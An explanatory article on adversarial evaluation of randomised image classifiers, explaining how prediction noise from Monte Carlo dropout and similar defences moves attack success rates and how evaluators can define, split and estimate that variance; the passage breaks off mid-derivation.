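# Telling real attack gains from random prediction noise in adversarial evaluation

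## Random predictions and attack success rates

Adversarial evaluation tests machine-learning models on inputs deliberately altered to make the models fail. To evaluate an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, researchers run an attack on each image in a test set. The attack success rate is the percentage of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers use it to rank attacks and to judge whether a defence works.

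Most classifiers are deterministic and always give the same image the same answer, so scoring a finished set of altered images twice gives the same success rate. Some classifiers draw random numbers for every prediction, so an image that fools the model once may not fool it the next time. The success rate then varies from run to run even though the attack hasn't changed. If a new attack beats an old one by one percentage point on such a model, the lead may be real, or it may come from the random numbers.

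### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model classifies it wrongly. In the typical case for images, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the change is too small for a person to notice, so people still recognise the original class while the model assigns another. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, misclassify a photograph of a panda by shifting its pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

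The evaluator has to fix in advance how large the change may be, since an attack with no limit could simply swap the picture for a picture of something else. Call the change δ and the perturbation limit ε. The usual rule is that the size of δ must not exceed ε, where "size" can mean the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, state the attacker's problem in this form:

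maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct class, and J is the loss. Training reduces the loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct class. Success rates for two attacks are comparable only if both attacks use the same limit and norm.

An attacker with full access to the network can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and his co-authors, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction:

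x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such a small change matters so much because many tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this perturbation shifts the output by ε·m·n, and n is large because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. Neural networks are not linear, but they argued that these networks behave linearly enough for the effect to carry over. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the one-step attack with ε = 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

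The gradient changes as the image moves, so one long step in the first direction is often not the best use of the allowance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe a refinement that takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time and clips the total change to the same ε; it gave better results than the single step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, brought into wide use, belongs to the same family. After each step it moves the image back to the nearest point inside the limit:

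xₖ₊₁ = Project(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ, y)))

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, under a stated definition of success. A common definition, which *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar-image classifiers, gives as a formula, takes only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack and measures the share that it misclassifies afterward. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, usually measured over the whole test set.

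Attack success rate is easy to confuse with the total error rate under attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack turns 630 of those 900 into errors. The attack success rate is 630/900, or 70%, and robust accuracy is 270/1,000, or 27%. The total error rate under attack is 730/1,000, or 73%, because it includes the 100 images that the model misclassified before the attack. The two rates differ by three points even without any randomness in the predictions.

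### Dropout, and dropout left on

The main case of a random classifier is based on dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output) to zero, with a new selection for each input. The pattern of zeros is called the dropout mask. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) explain in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that dropout is meant to stop units from depending too closely on one another. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and scale the weights down to compensate, and the network becomes deterministic again.

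Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The reason for doing so comes from Bayesian statistics, and needs a short detour.

An ordinary network has one set of weights, and even a lot of training data does not guarantee that they are the right ones.

 Many other settings of the weights would fit the same data about as well. A Bayesian neural network keeps all of them in play. As Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, set it out, the modeller starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and the training data D turn it into a posterior, p(ω | D), which gives more probability to the weight settings ω that explain the data better. The prediction is an average over the posterior:

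p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) describes how a Bayesian neural network makes predictions in practice, by drawing several networks from the posterior and averaging their outputs. The average is concentrated on one class when the networks agree about an image and spread over several when they disagree.

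Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a network of useful size, so Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed a substitute that takes less computation. They used variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as its form allows. Sampling from their q means taking a fixed weight matrix and setting randomly chosen columns to zero, so each sample is a network with a dropout mask. They showed that ordinary dropout training, with the usual penalty on large weights, minimises an approximate version of the variational objective. On this reading, a network trained with dropout has already fitted q, and each random mask at test time stands in for one sample from the posterior.

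Prediction is then simple. Run the network T times on the same image, each time with a new mask, and average:

ȳ(x) = (1/T) Σₜ f(x, ωₜ), for t = 1, …, T

Each run with one mask is a pass, and the predicted class is the one with the highest average over the passes. The variance of the passes around their average, ȳ(x), estimates how uncertain the model is. For regression, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant for noise in the data. The method needs no change to training beyond ordinary dropout layers, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that it remains a widely used baseline.

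In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) adapted ResNet-50, a standard image network, to sort simulated pictures of ordnance into four classes. They dropped 10% of the units in one layer and averaged 100 passes. For one image, the uncertainty estimate rose from 0.222 on the clean version to 2.454 under a PGD attack with ε = 0.02. The one-step attack with ε = 0.001 also made the model misclassify the image, but the estimate rose only to 0.278. This is only one image, but it suggests that a wrong answer can have nearly the same variance as a right one. Lekhak and colleagues also note that the estimates can vary across runs.

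Researchers disagree about whether dropout approximates the posterior well. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, call the method essentially non-Bayesian. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found that the theory behind the method has an ill-defined objective. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found in small regression tests that the variance stayed almost flat where Bayesian models grew less certain. Attack success rates are noisy either way, because the dropout masks are drawn at random.

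The randomness in the prediction comes from averaging over a finite number of masks. An average over T masks changes with the draw because it only estimates the average over all possible masks, which is fixed. Suppose that, for an attacked image in a two-class problem, the full average gives the correct class a probability of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.2 from one pass to the next. The model then gets the image wrong about 38% of the time with T = 10, 16% with T = 100, and less than 0.1% with T = 1,000. If the full average is 0.50, however, the model gets the image wrong about half the time no matter how many passes the evaluator runs.

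Däubener and Fischer describe this geometrically. Each prediction uses a new set of draws, so the decision boundary (the surface in image space where the predicted class changes) shifts slightly each time. The attacker computes a gradient from one set of masks, and the model classifies the finished image with another.

### Other sources of randomness

Monte Carlo dropout is only one way for a prediction to become random. The other common ones are these:

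- Random input transformations: the software resizes, pads or crops the picture at random before the network classifies it.
- Added noise: in randomised smoothing, which NIST counts among the more resilient defences, the system adds Gaussian noise to the input and returns the most likely class under that noise.
- Diffusion purification: a diffusion model, trained to turn noise into images, adds noise to the picture and removes it again, in the hope of removing the attacker's change as well.
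- Sampled text: a language model usually picks each next word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can get different answers.

### The thousand-image example

An invented example helps show how far chance can move a success rate. Before an attack, a model correctly classifies all 1,000 images in a test set. The attack has finished, and the adversarial images are saved and fixed. The evaluator scores each image once by averaging T passes of the model into one prediction and checking whether the attack succeeded. The success probability of image i, written pᵢ, is the chance that one scoring of it counts as a success. For 600 images, pᵢ is 1, so the attack always works. For another 200 it is 0, and the remaining 200 lie so close to the decision boundary that it is one half.

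The expected number of successes is 600 + 100 = 700, a success rate of 70%. All of the movement around that figure comes from the 200 undecided images, which behave like 200 tosses of a fair coin. The number of heads in 200 tosses has a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), about 7.1, and 7.1 images out of 1,000 are 0.71 percentage points. This is prediction noise: variation that comes from the model's random draws while the inputs stay fixed. About 95% of runs will land between 68.6% and 71.4%. (A test set with 700 certain successes and 300 certain failures would also score 70%, and would do so every time.)

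The gap between two runs is noisier than either run's result, because both runs vary randomly. The variances add, so the gap between two runs of the same attack has a standard deviation of √(50 + 50) = 10 images, or 1.0 point. About a third of such pairs of runs differ by a point or more in either direction, and about one in twenty differ by two points or more.

If a researcher adds a component that has no effect on the attack, the old version might still score 69.6% and the new one 70.8%. A reader can't distinguish this from a real improvement of 1.2 points when the table reports only one run per attack. The arithmetic also depends on every image getting its own random masks. If the software reuses one set of masks for a whole batch, the predictions for those images can flip together, and the swings may be larger.

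Spreads of this size occur in real evaluations. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) reports five runs of an attack, using the same queries each time, on language models that look up documents before they answer. Across 27 combinations of dataset and model, the standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 1.36 to 2.70 points and averaged 2.06. Those runs repeated the attack as well as the scoring, so the figure includes both prediction noise and the attack's own randomness and is not directly comparable to the 0.71 points above. However, both sources of randomness affect comparisons between single runs. At 2.06 points per run, the difference between two independent runs of an unchanged attack would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points.

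## Deciding what counts as a successful attack on a random model

The 70% in the thousand-image example is the share of submissions that succeed when the attacker submits each altered image once. Extra tries make no difference on a deterministic model, but on a random model an attacker with five tries per image does better than an attacker with one, using the same images. So the evaluator has to choose which success rate to use before measuring the noise in it.

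What counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The first thing to specify is the attacker's aim. In malware detection, the paper points out, the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Against image classifiers, the attacker usually aims for any wrong class. For a random model, the threat model also needs to specify how many tries the attacker gets and what the deployed system does with its random draws.

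### Five success rates from the same images

The plainest rate is the average of the success probabilities pᵢ over the N images:

S(one try) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ

Now let the attacker submit the same image k times, with new random draws for each submission. All k tries fail with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the share of images that succeed at least once is, on average:

S(at least one of k) = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

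If the attack is only useful when it works every time, the rate is:

S(all k) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢᵏ

With k = 5 in the thousand-image example, the 600 certain successes and 200 certain failures count the same way under all three definitions. Each of the 200 undecided images has a 1/32 chance of failing all five tries and the same chance of succeeding on all five, so on average 193.75 succeed at least once and 6.25 succeed every time. The attack's expected success rate is 79.4% if one success in five is enough, 70% for a single try, and 60.6% if all five tries must succeed.

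The power of k has to be applied to each image's probability before averaging. Putting the overall success rate of 70% into 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives 99.8%, which would be right only if every image had a success probability of 0.7.

As the number of tries grows, the example's success rate approaches 80% if one success is enough and 60% if every try must succeed. With real classifiers, though, an image's success probability can be tiny without being zero. At pᵢ = 0.001, a single try almost always fails, but the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 63%. A rate for "at least one success" therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the number of tries, k.

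Averaging works differently from retrying. The number of passes T is part of each scoring, so pᵢ depends on it:

pᵢ(T) = probability that the average over T passes gives a wrong class

As T grows, pᵢ(T) goes to 1 if the average over all possible masks picks a wrong class, and to 0 if it picks the right one (an exact tie is the exception). The success rate against this fully averaged classifier is the share of images it gets wrong. In the thousand-image example, that could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of the 200 undecided images it gets wrong. Splitting 100 passes into five predictions of 20 gives an attacker five chances, each against a less steady model than a single prediction averaged over all 100.

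The evaluator also has to say how the system combines the passes. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, average the class probabilities, and note that most earlier work on such defences let each pass vote for one class. The two rules can give different predictions. If three passes in a two-class problem give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.57, so averaging picks the correct class, but voting picks the wrong one by two to one. Sitawarin and colleagues found that averaging worked better for their defence.

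The last definition removes the randomness. If the software resets its random number generator to the same seed before every prediction, an image meets the same masks each time, and it either always succeeds or never does:

S(seed s) = share of images that succeed under seed s

Averaged over all seeds, this equals the single-try rate. Any one seed gives a figure near that rate, about 70% in the example, and rerunning the scoring with the same seed gives exactly the same figure.

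| Definition of success | Value for image i | Thousand-image example | Threat it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | pᵢ | 70% | An attacker with a single chance |
| At least one of 5 tries | 1 − (1 − pᵢ)⁵ | 79.4% | An attacker who can retry |
| All 5 tries | pᵢ⁵ | 60.6% | An attack that must work every time |
| Fully averaged classifier | 0 or 1 | Between 60% and 80% | A system that averages very many passes |
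| One fixed seed | 0 or 1 | One repeatable figure near 70% | A system that reuses its random draws |

### Who can retry

Wang, Fu and colleagues, in *DiffHammer*, a study of diffusion purification, use a login as their example of an attack where one success is enough. They score each image several times and count it as broken if the attack succeeds at least once. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, add that login systems typically block an attacker after a certain number of attempts, commonly ten, but that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of past attempts and allow an unlimited number. A single try is the right model when one failure gives the attacker away. The all-k rate suits cases such as a tampered sign that a car's camera reads in several frames, provided the car acts only if every frame agrees and the draws are independent.

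These distinctions matter because many images can be undecided. Wang and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images (small colour pictures in ten classes) with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value, and scored each one ten times against DiffPure, a widely studied purification defence. For 46.3% of the images, more than twice the share in the thousand-image example, the attack succeeded in some scorings and failed in others.

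Kassis and colleagues ran the same attack method against DiffPure under two definitions of success. Robust accuracy was 17.19% when one wrong answer in ten purifications counted as a success, and 39.45% when the attack had to change the majority vote of the ten. Part of that gap comes from how often they checked for success. They checked during the attack and stopped at the first success, so under the first rule an image had far more than ten chances to be misclassified over up to 100 attack steps.

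The retry rate also takes more data to estimate. Wang and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate for k tries exists only if the evaluator scores each image at least k times. The reason is algebraic: (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ is a polynomial of degree k in pᵢ, and the expected value of anything computed from R scorings is a polynomial of degree at most R. With enough scorings, the estimate is a matter of counting. If s of the R scorings succeed, the estimated chance that k tries all fail is the share of k-sized subsets that contain no success:

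C(R − s, k) / C(R, k)

where C(R, k) is the number of ways to choose k scorings out of R. One success in ten scorings gives C(9, 5)/C(10, 5) = 126/252, so the estimated chance of at least one success in five tries is 50%. An evaluator who scores each image only once has to treat every failure as permanent, and in the thousand-image example would report about 70% for five tries when the true figure is 79.4%.

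### Retrying against randomised smoothing

An attacker can resubmit one input to a random model until the model gets it wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) treat this as a reason to avoid random defences altogether in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. Their attacker needs to see only the predicted class and does no optimisation during the retries. The paper calls the attacker's advantage the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

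Suppose a random model classifies an input correctly with probability p (1 − pᵢ in the notation above). It is correct on all N tries with probability pᴺ, which shrinks as N grows unless p is exactly 1. A fixed-seed version of the model gives the same answer on every try, so its accuracy doesn't change as N grows.

Lucas and colleagues state the resulting inequality for each input, which is slightly too strong. If the random model classifies an image correctly 90% of the time, a model fixed to an unlucky seed will misclassify it on every try, whereas the random model still has a 59% chance of being right five times in a row. The inequality does hold on average over seeds. In this example, the fixed-seed model has a 90% chance of being right on every try, however many there are, compared with the random model's 59% over five tries. The argument therefore works for expected accuracy on a test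 set.

They tested it on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. For every CIFAR-10 test image, they made 100,000 copies with Gaussian noise and classified each once. They then shuffled the answers, split them into groups of n and took the most common class in each group as one prediction of the smoothed model. With n = 100, this gives 1,000 predictions per image, enough to estimate p quite precisely and to work out how accuracy falls as the attacker gets more tries. The fixed-seed version used the same noise for every prediction, so one prediction per image was enough.

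The random version was less robust than the fixed-seed version at every n tested, including 100, the number of copies used in the original smoothing work. Even with 100 copies, the vote on some images is so close to a tie that the answer changes when the vote is repeated.

This experiment used unaltered test images, so it measures how far retrying alone can get. An actual attack would probably leave more images near a tie. In Wang and colleagues' baseline for DiffPure, single predictions on unaltered images were right 90.98% of the time, but only 76.56% of the images came through repeated scoring without an error. Under the "at least one success" rule, an attacker who changes nothing therefore already succeeds on about 23% of the images. An evaluator who reports a retry rate without that baseline credits the attack with errors that the model makes anyway.

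A fixed seed has its own weakness because the attacker may discover it. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness at prediction time as a legitimate secret, because the attacker can know its distribution without knowing the next draw. They reject a single fixed random vector added to the model's output, since an attacker could recover it by comparing the observed output with the expected one. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback for randomised smoothing, which guarantees mathematically that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. That guarantee no longer holds once the noise is fixed and known. In their attacks, however, the fixed-seed versions of two of the three defences held up about as well as the originals.

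### The averaged classifier as the target

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, start from the opposite worry, that an evaluator will mistake an unlucky draw for a successful attack. Their defence takes an image through 1,500 small, noisy steps that are meant to wash out the attacker's change, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier f. Writing T(x) for the randomly cleaned image (a different T from the number of passes), they define the model under test as the average over all possible cleanings:

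F(x) = E[f(T(x))]

F is fixed, like the average over all dropout masks, and more passes give a closer estimate of it. Hill and colleagues argue that a fair evaluation has to test F, and that an attacker should use enough passes to approximate F well before declaring success. Earlier evaluations had used a single pass, or the 10 to 30 that the attack itself needed. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, the predicted class of many images changed from one average of about 10 passes to the next, but the model consistently classified those images correctly when it averaged about 150 passes.

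Their procedure therefore first classifies the unaltered image with 150 passes, and counts it as misclassified before the attack if the answer is wrong. This settles another ambiguity, because a random model can classify the same unaltered image correctly on one pass and wrongly on another. Each attack step then uses 15 passes, both to compute the gradient and to check whether the attack may have succeeded. When the 15-pass average is wrong, the procedure checks the same image again with 150 passes, and it records a success only if that average is wrong too. They use fewer passes at each step only to save computation.

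The number 150 is a practical choice for their defence and won't necessarily suit another. The borderline image from the dropout example has a full average of 0.52 for the correct class and a standard deviation of 0.2 between passes. The averaged classifier gets it right, but a 150-pass average would still get it wrong about 11% of the time. An attack that triggers the check at many steps gives such an image many chances to fail. Hill and colleagues say that some of the late successes in their longest runs were likely due to leftover randomness.

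A strict rule for success also doesn't stop a weak attack from making a defence look more robust than it is. Hill and colleagues reported 54.9% robust accuracy. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, kept the classifier averaged over 50 passes as the target and attacked a version of the defence with smoother activation functions. An attack of the original kind left 49.8% robust accuracy, and one using exact gradients left 6.08%.

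Du and colleagues also show that averaging predictions over more passes can widen the measured gap between two attacks. They saved the finished adversarial images and scored them with 1 pass and with 50. Against a diffusion defence on 510 CIFAR-10 images, the extra passes lowered robust accuracy under their own attack from 45.69% to 42.75%, but raised it under an older attack, DiffAttack, from 55.49% to 61.57%. The new attack's lead grew from 9.8 points to 18.8. Averaging strengthens whichever answer most passes already give, so an image that fools the model in 60% of passes tends to become a reliable success for the attack, and one that fools it in 40% a reliable failure.

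### Choosing between the two views

Hill and colleagues are right that a chance error is little evidence of an attack's quality, and their averaged classifier, F, is a sensible target for measuring the effect of the perturbation itself. The case for using it to measure the security of a deployed system is weaker. Kassis and colleagues note that purification defences typically clean an image once and classify the result. The attacker then faces a single random pass rather than F, and gains as much from a chance error as from an effective perturbation. A system that averages 100 passes is closer to F, but the smoothing experiment suggests that retrying can still help the attacker.

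The retry rate has the opposite fault for comparing attacks, because it favors any attack that leaves many images undecided. Suppose attack A always fools the model on 700 of the 1,000 images and never on the other 300, while attack B always fools it on 600, half the time on 200, and never on the remaining 200. With one try, they tie at 70%. With five tries, B leads by 9.4 points if one success is enough, and A leads by the same margin if all five must succeed. These are expected values, so more scoring won't settle which attack is better.

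The single-try rate is the best main figure for most comparisons, with T set to the number of passes the deployed system uses. It requires no assumption about the number of retries, and even one scoring per image gives an unbiased estimate. If the attacker can plausibly retry, the evaluator can also report the rate for a stated k, alongside the same rate on unaltered images. If the evaluator publishes the number of successes and scorings for each image, readers can calculate the rate for any k up to the number of scorings. They can't calculate the rate for a different T from those counts, so an evaluator who expects readers to want it should also save the adversarial images.

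## Measuring how much the success rate moves by chance

The 0.71 points of prediction noise in the thousand-image example came from knowing every success probability pᵢ. A real evaluator has to estimate them, which means finishing the attack first and then only rescoring:

1. Run the attack to the end and save the altered images. Nothing about them changes from here on.
2. Fix the list of images that count, so that the denominator stays the same in every scoring.
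3. Score every image R times, using the T passes per scoring that the definition of success prescribes and new random draws for every image and every scoring.
4. Keep the individual results as a table with N rows and R columns, with a 1 for each success and a 0 for each failure.

The share of ones in row i estimates pᵢ. With R = 10, this estimate is rough for any single image, since an image with pᵢ near 0.5 can easily show anywhere from two to eight successes. But the noise in the overall rate depends on an average over all the rows, which the table estimates much more precisely.

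### Splitting the variance

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise from data noise, which comes from testing these N inputs and not others like them. Wang developed the distinction for language models and says that ordinary classifiers have no interesting prediction noise, because they can just give their best answer. A classifier with dropout left on at test time is an exception.

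The split takes a few lines of algebra. Pick an image at random, score it once, and write 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If p̄ is the average of the pᵢ, the variance of that result is p̄(1 − p̄), as for any yes-or-no outcome. The two components are:

variance of pᵢ across images = mean of pᵢ² − p̄²

mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = p̄ − mean of pᵢ²

When the two are added, the mean of pᵢ² cancels and p̄ − p̄² remains, which is the total. For a success rate over N independently drawn images, each scored once with its own random draws, every term shrinks by a factor of N:

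Var(success rate) = (1/N) · [variance of pᵢ + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

In the thousand-image example, p̄ is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the 200 undecided images contribute prediction noise, which comes to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The remaining 0.16 is data noise.

| Component | Variance per image | Standard deviation of the rate (N = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Data noise | 0.16 | 1.26 points |
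| Prediction noise | 0.05 | 0.71 points |
| Total | 0.21 | 1.45 points |

The total variance depends only on p̄. A deterministic model with a 70% success rate also has a total variance of 0.21, all of it data noise. So when each image is scored once, the textbook error bar, √(p̄(1 − p̄)/N), already includes prediction noise, and adding the 0.71 points would count that noise twice.

Which figure to report depends on the claim. The expected spread is 0.71 points for rerunning the scoring on the same saved images and 1.45 points for testing the attack on 1,000 new images from the same source. Wang criticises benchmark reports that give only the spread between reruns, because it leaves out data noise, and accepts it only when the evaluation is solely about those particular test items.

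Averaging R scorings per image divides the prediction term of the variance by R but doesn't change the data term. In the example, ten scorings per image reduce prediction noise from 0.71 to 0.22 points, but total noise falls only from 1.45 to 1.28 points.

The same algebra applies to the retry rates if we count a block of k tries as one scoring. If one success in five tries is enough, each undecided image succeeds with probability 31/32, and prediction noise in the example drops to 0.25 points.

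### Estimating the two parts from the table

Putting the observed shares straight into these formulas gives the wrong answer, because a share based on few scorings is itself noisy. If image i succeeded sᵢ times out of R, the corrected estimates are:

prediction variance ≈ average over images of sᵢ(R − sᵢ) / [R(R − 1)]

data variance ≈ variance of sᵢ/R across images − (prediction variance)/R

With R = 2, the first formula reduces to half the share of images on which the two scorings disagree. In the thousand-image example, they would disagree on about 100 images, which gives the expected 0.05. The uncorrected variance of the shares would be about 0.185, and subtracting 0.05/2 corrects it to 0.16. With R = 1, no split is possible because every estimated pᵢ is 0 or 1.

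The correction matters most when there are many images and each is scored only a few times. Adding images makes the average more precise but doesn't remove a bias that every row has. In one of Wang's tests, which compared two models with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of data variance was still off by about 70% with 2,000 questions.

Many papers simply repeat the whole evaluation a few times and report the standard deviation of the final scores. This estimates the same prediction noise but discards most of the information. Wang simulated 100 questions with five coin-flip answers each and estimated the noise both ways from the same data. The estimate from the five final scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the per-question results.

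In the thousand-image example, the standard deviation estimated from the overall success rates of five runs would fall between about 0.25 and 1.18 points in 95% of cases. Estimated from the per-image results of the same five runs, it would fall between 0.69 and 0.72. An evaluator who has already done the five runs only has to save the table of per-image results to get the more precise estimate.

### Adding the attack's own randomness

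So far the altered images have stayed fixed. Most attacks on random models are themselves random, since they use elements such as a random starting point or a gradient computed from sampled masks. A second run of the attack would therefore produce different images with different success probabilities, and this variation is attack-run noise.

To measure the variance that the attack's own randomness adds, the evaluator has to run the attack several times on the same original images with different seeds, and score each finished set R times. Rescoring a single finished set can't reveal this variance. For each original image, the evaluator estimates the attack's contribution by taking the variance of the estimated success probability across runs and subtracting the prediction variance divided by R. Averaging these estimates over the images gives the third term.

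When an evaluator reruns everything on the same images, the variance from the attack run adds to the variance from prediction. The total variance over new images may already include it. Suppose that in a variant of the example, the random start alone determines the outcome for 100 images. Half the time the attack produces an image that always succeeds, and half the time it produces one that never does. Another 550 images always succeed, 150 never do, and 200 are undecided as before. The total variance per image is still 0.21, but the 0.16 that came from the choice of images now divides into 0.135 for the choice of images and 0.025 for the attack run. Rerunning the attack and the scoring on the same 1,000 images gives a variance of 0.025 + 0.05 per image, so the standard deviation of the success rate is 0.87 points instead of 0.71.

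This holds if the attack draws its random numbers separately for each image. If an attack computes one perturbation for the whole test set, or trains one helper network, chance can raise or lower its success on all the images at once. This adds variation beyond the 0.21, and testing more images doesn't reduce it.

### Ten repeats on dropout networks

Däubener and Fischer provide a measured case, with repeated accuracies for several random networks. Two are wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 with Monte Carlo dropout, one dropping 30% of units and the other 60%. The attack was a single gradient step with a limit of 0.3 on the Euclidean length of the change, and its gradient came from 100 draws. Däubener and Fischer estimated each accuracy ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation, in percent:

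| Passes (T) | Dropout 0.3, clean | Dropout 0.3, attacked | Dropout 0.6, clean | Dropout 0.6, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.08 ± 0.13 | 42.64 ± 0.39 | 92.68 ± 0.15 | 47.18 ± 0.70 |
| 5 | 92.57 ± 0.05 | 42.73 ± 0.31 | 93.51 ± 0.09 | 47.00 ± 0.38 |
| 10 | 92.66 ± 0.06 | 42.69 ± 0.37 | 93.60 ± 0.06 | 47.01 ± 0.33 |
| 100 | 92.74 ± 0.03 | 42.82 ± 0.17 | 93.69 ± 0.04 | 47.02 ± 0.20 |

With one pass, the network with more dropout had a standard deviation of 0.70 points under attack. Two single runs of the same evaluation would then differ by a point or more about 30% of the time. On clean images the standard deviation was only 0.15.

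In the table, accuracy is three to six times as noisy under attack, but the attack itself may not explain the whole gap. Däubener and Fischer don't state how many images the attacked rows used, or whether they recomputed the attack for each repeat. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. Since p̄(1 − p̄) is never more than 0.25, independent draws on 10,000 images can't produce a standard deviation above 0.5 points. Recomputing the attack wouldn't raise that limit, as long as its randomness is also independent for each image.

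The 0.70 is above the ceiling, but a standard deviation estimated from ten repeats is imprecise enough that this one value could be due to chance. The same table covers four random networks on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures that also has 10,000 test images. Their one-pass values under attack range from 0.79 to 1.19, which chance is unlikely to explain. Either the attacked rows used fewer images, or the images shared random draws.

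Fewer images seems plausible, because many figures in the paper's supplement use only the first 1,000 test images. If the clean rows used 10,000 and the attacked rows 1,000, the attacked rows would be √10, or 3.2, times as noisy without any difference in the predictions. The measured ratio for the dropout networks averages about 5 over the four values of T, so an effect of the attack would remain, but only by a factor of about 1.6. (On this assumption, the 0.70 points correspond to a prediction variance of 0.049 per image, almost the same as in the thousand-image example.)

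### Why attacked images are noisier

We have good reason to expect the random masks to have some effect. An image's margin is the average probability of the correct class over all possible masks, minus the average probability of the strongest wrong class. The fully averaged classifier gets the image right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Random draws can change the answer only if the margin is small compared with the noise in the prediction.

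Most clean images have large positive margins, so their predictions rarely change. An attack lowers the margins until it reaches the perturbation limit, leaving many of them just above or below zero. When robust accuracy is between 42% and 48%, as in the table, zero is near the middle of the distribution of margins, where there are often many images, but when clean accuracy is above 92%, zero is in the tail.

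By the same reasoning, a much stronger attack should be less noisy. If it pushes nearly all the images far past the decision boundary, the model misclassifies them on every draw and the success rate barely changes. Noise is likely to be worst for attacks with moderate success rates, which are also the ones where a small improvement would be visible.

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, found a related difference in networks that assign a class to every pixel of an image. They applied random changes to the input images, such as JPEG compression at a random quality or blur of a random width. On clean images, the score (the overlap between predicted and true regions) changed by about 2% at most. On attacked images, the same changes undid much of the attack's damage. The attack didn't account for the random changes, so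 the experiment shows how fragile such perturbations are but doesn't directly measure the noise between draws. The overall score varied little over nine random trials, possibly because it pools all the pixels of 346 images.

### Why averaging more passes helps so slowly

The standard deviation of an average usually falls with the square root of the number of terms, so averaging 100 passes should cut it to a tenth of its value for one pass. In Däubener and Fischer's results under attack, it fell only from 0.39 to 0.17 and from 0.70 to 0.20.

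The square-root rule holds for the predicted probabilities of a single image, but the success rate counts wrong answers, and an image exactly on the decision boundary is equally likely to be classified right or wrong at any T. More passes narrow the band of margins around the boundary where the classification is close to random. The width of that band falls as 1/√T, and so does the number of images in it. Because the standard deviation of the number of wrong answers grows with the square root of the number of images in the band, the standard deviation of the success rate falls as T^(−1/4).

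Neither Wang nor Däubener and Fischer give this rule, but it follows from a short calculation. Let mᵢ be the margin of image i and s the standard deviation of the margin from one pass to the next. The average over T passes has a standard deviation of s/√T and is roughly normal, so the chance that it comes out negative is:

pᵢ(T) = Φ(−mᵢ√T / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let f(m) be the density of margins among the attacked images. The mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is then:

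∫ f(m) · Φ(m√T/s) · Φ(−m√T/s) dm

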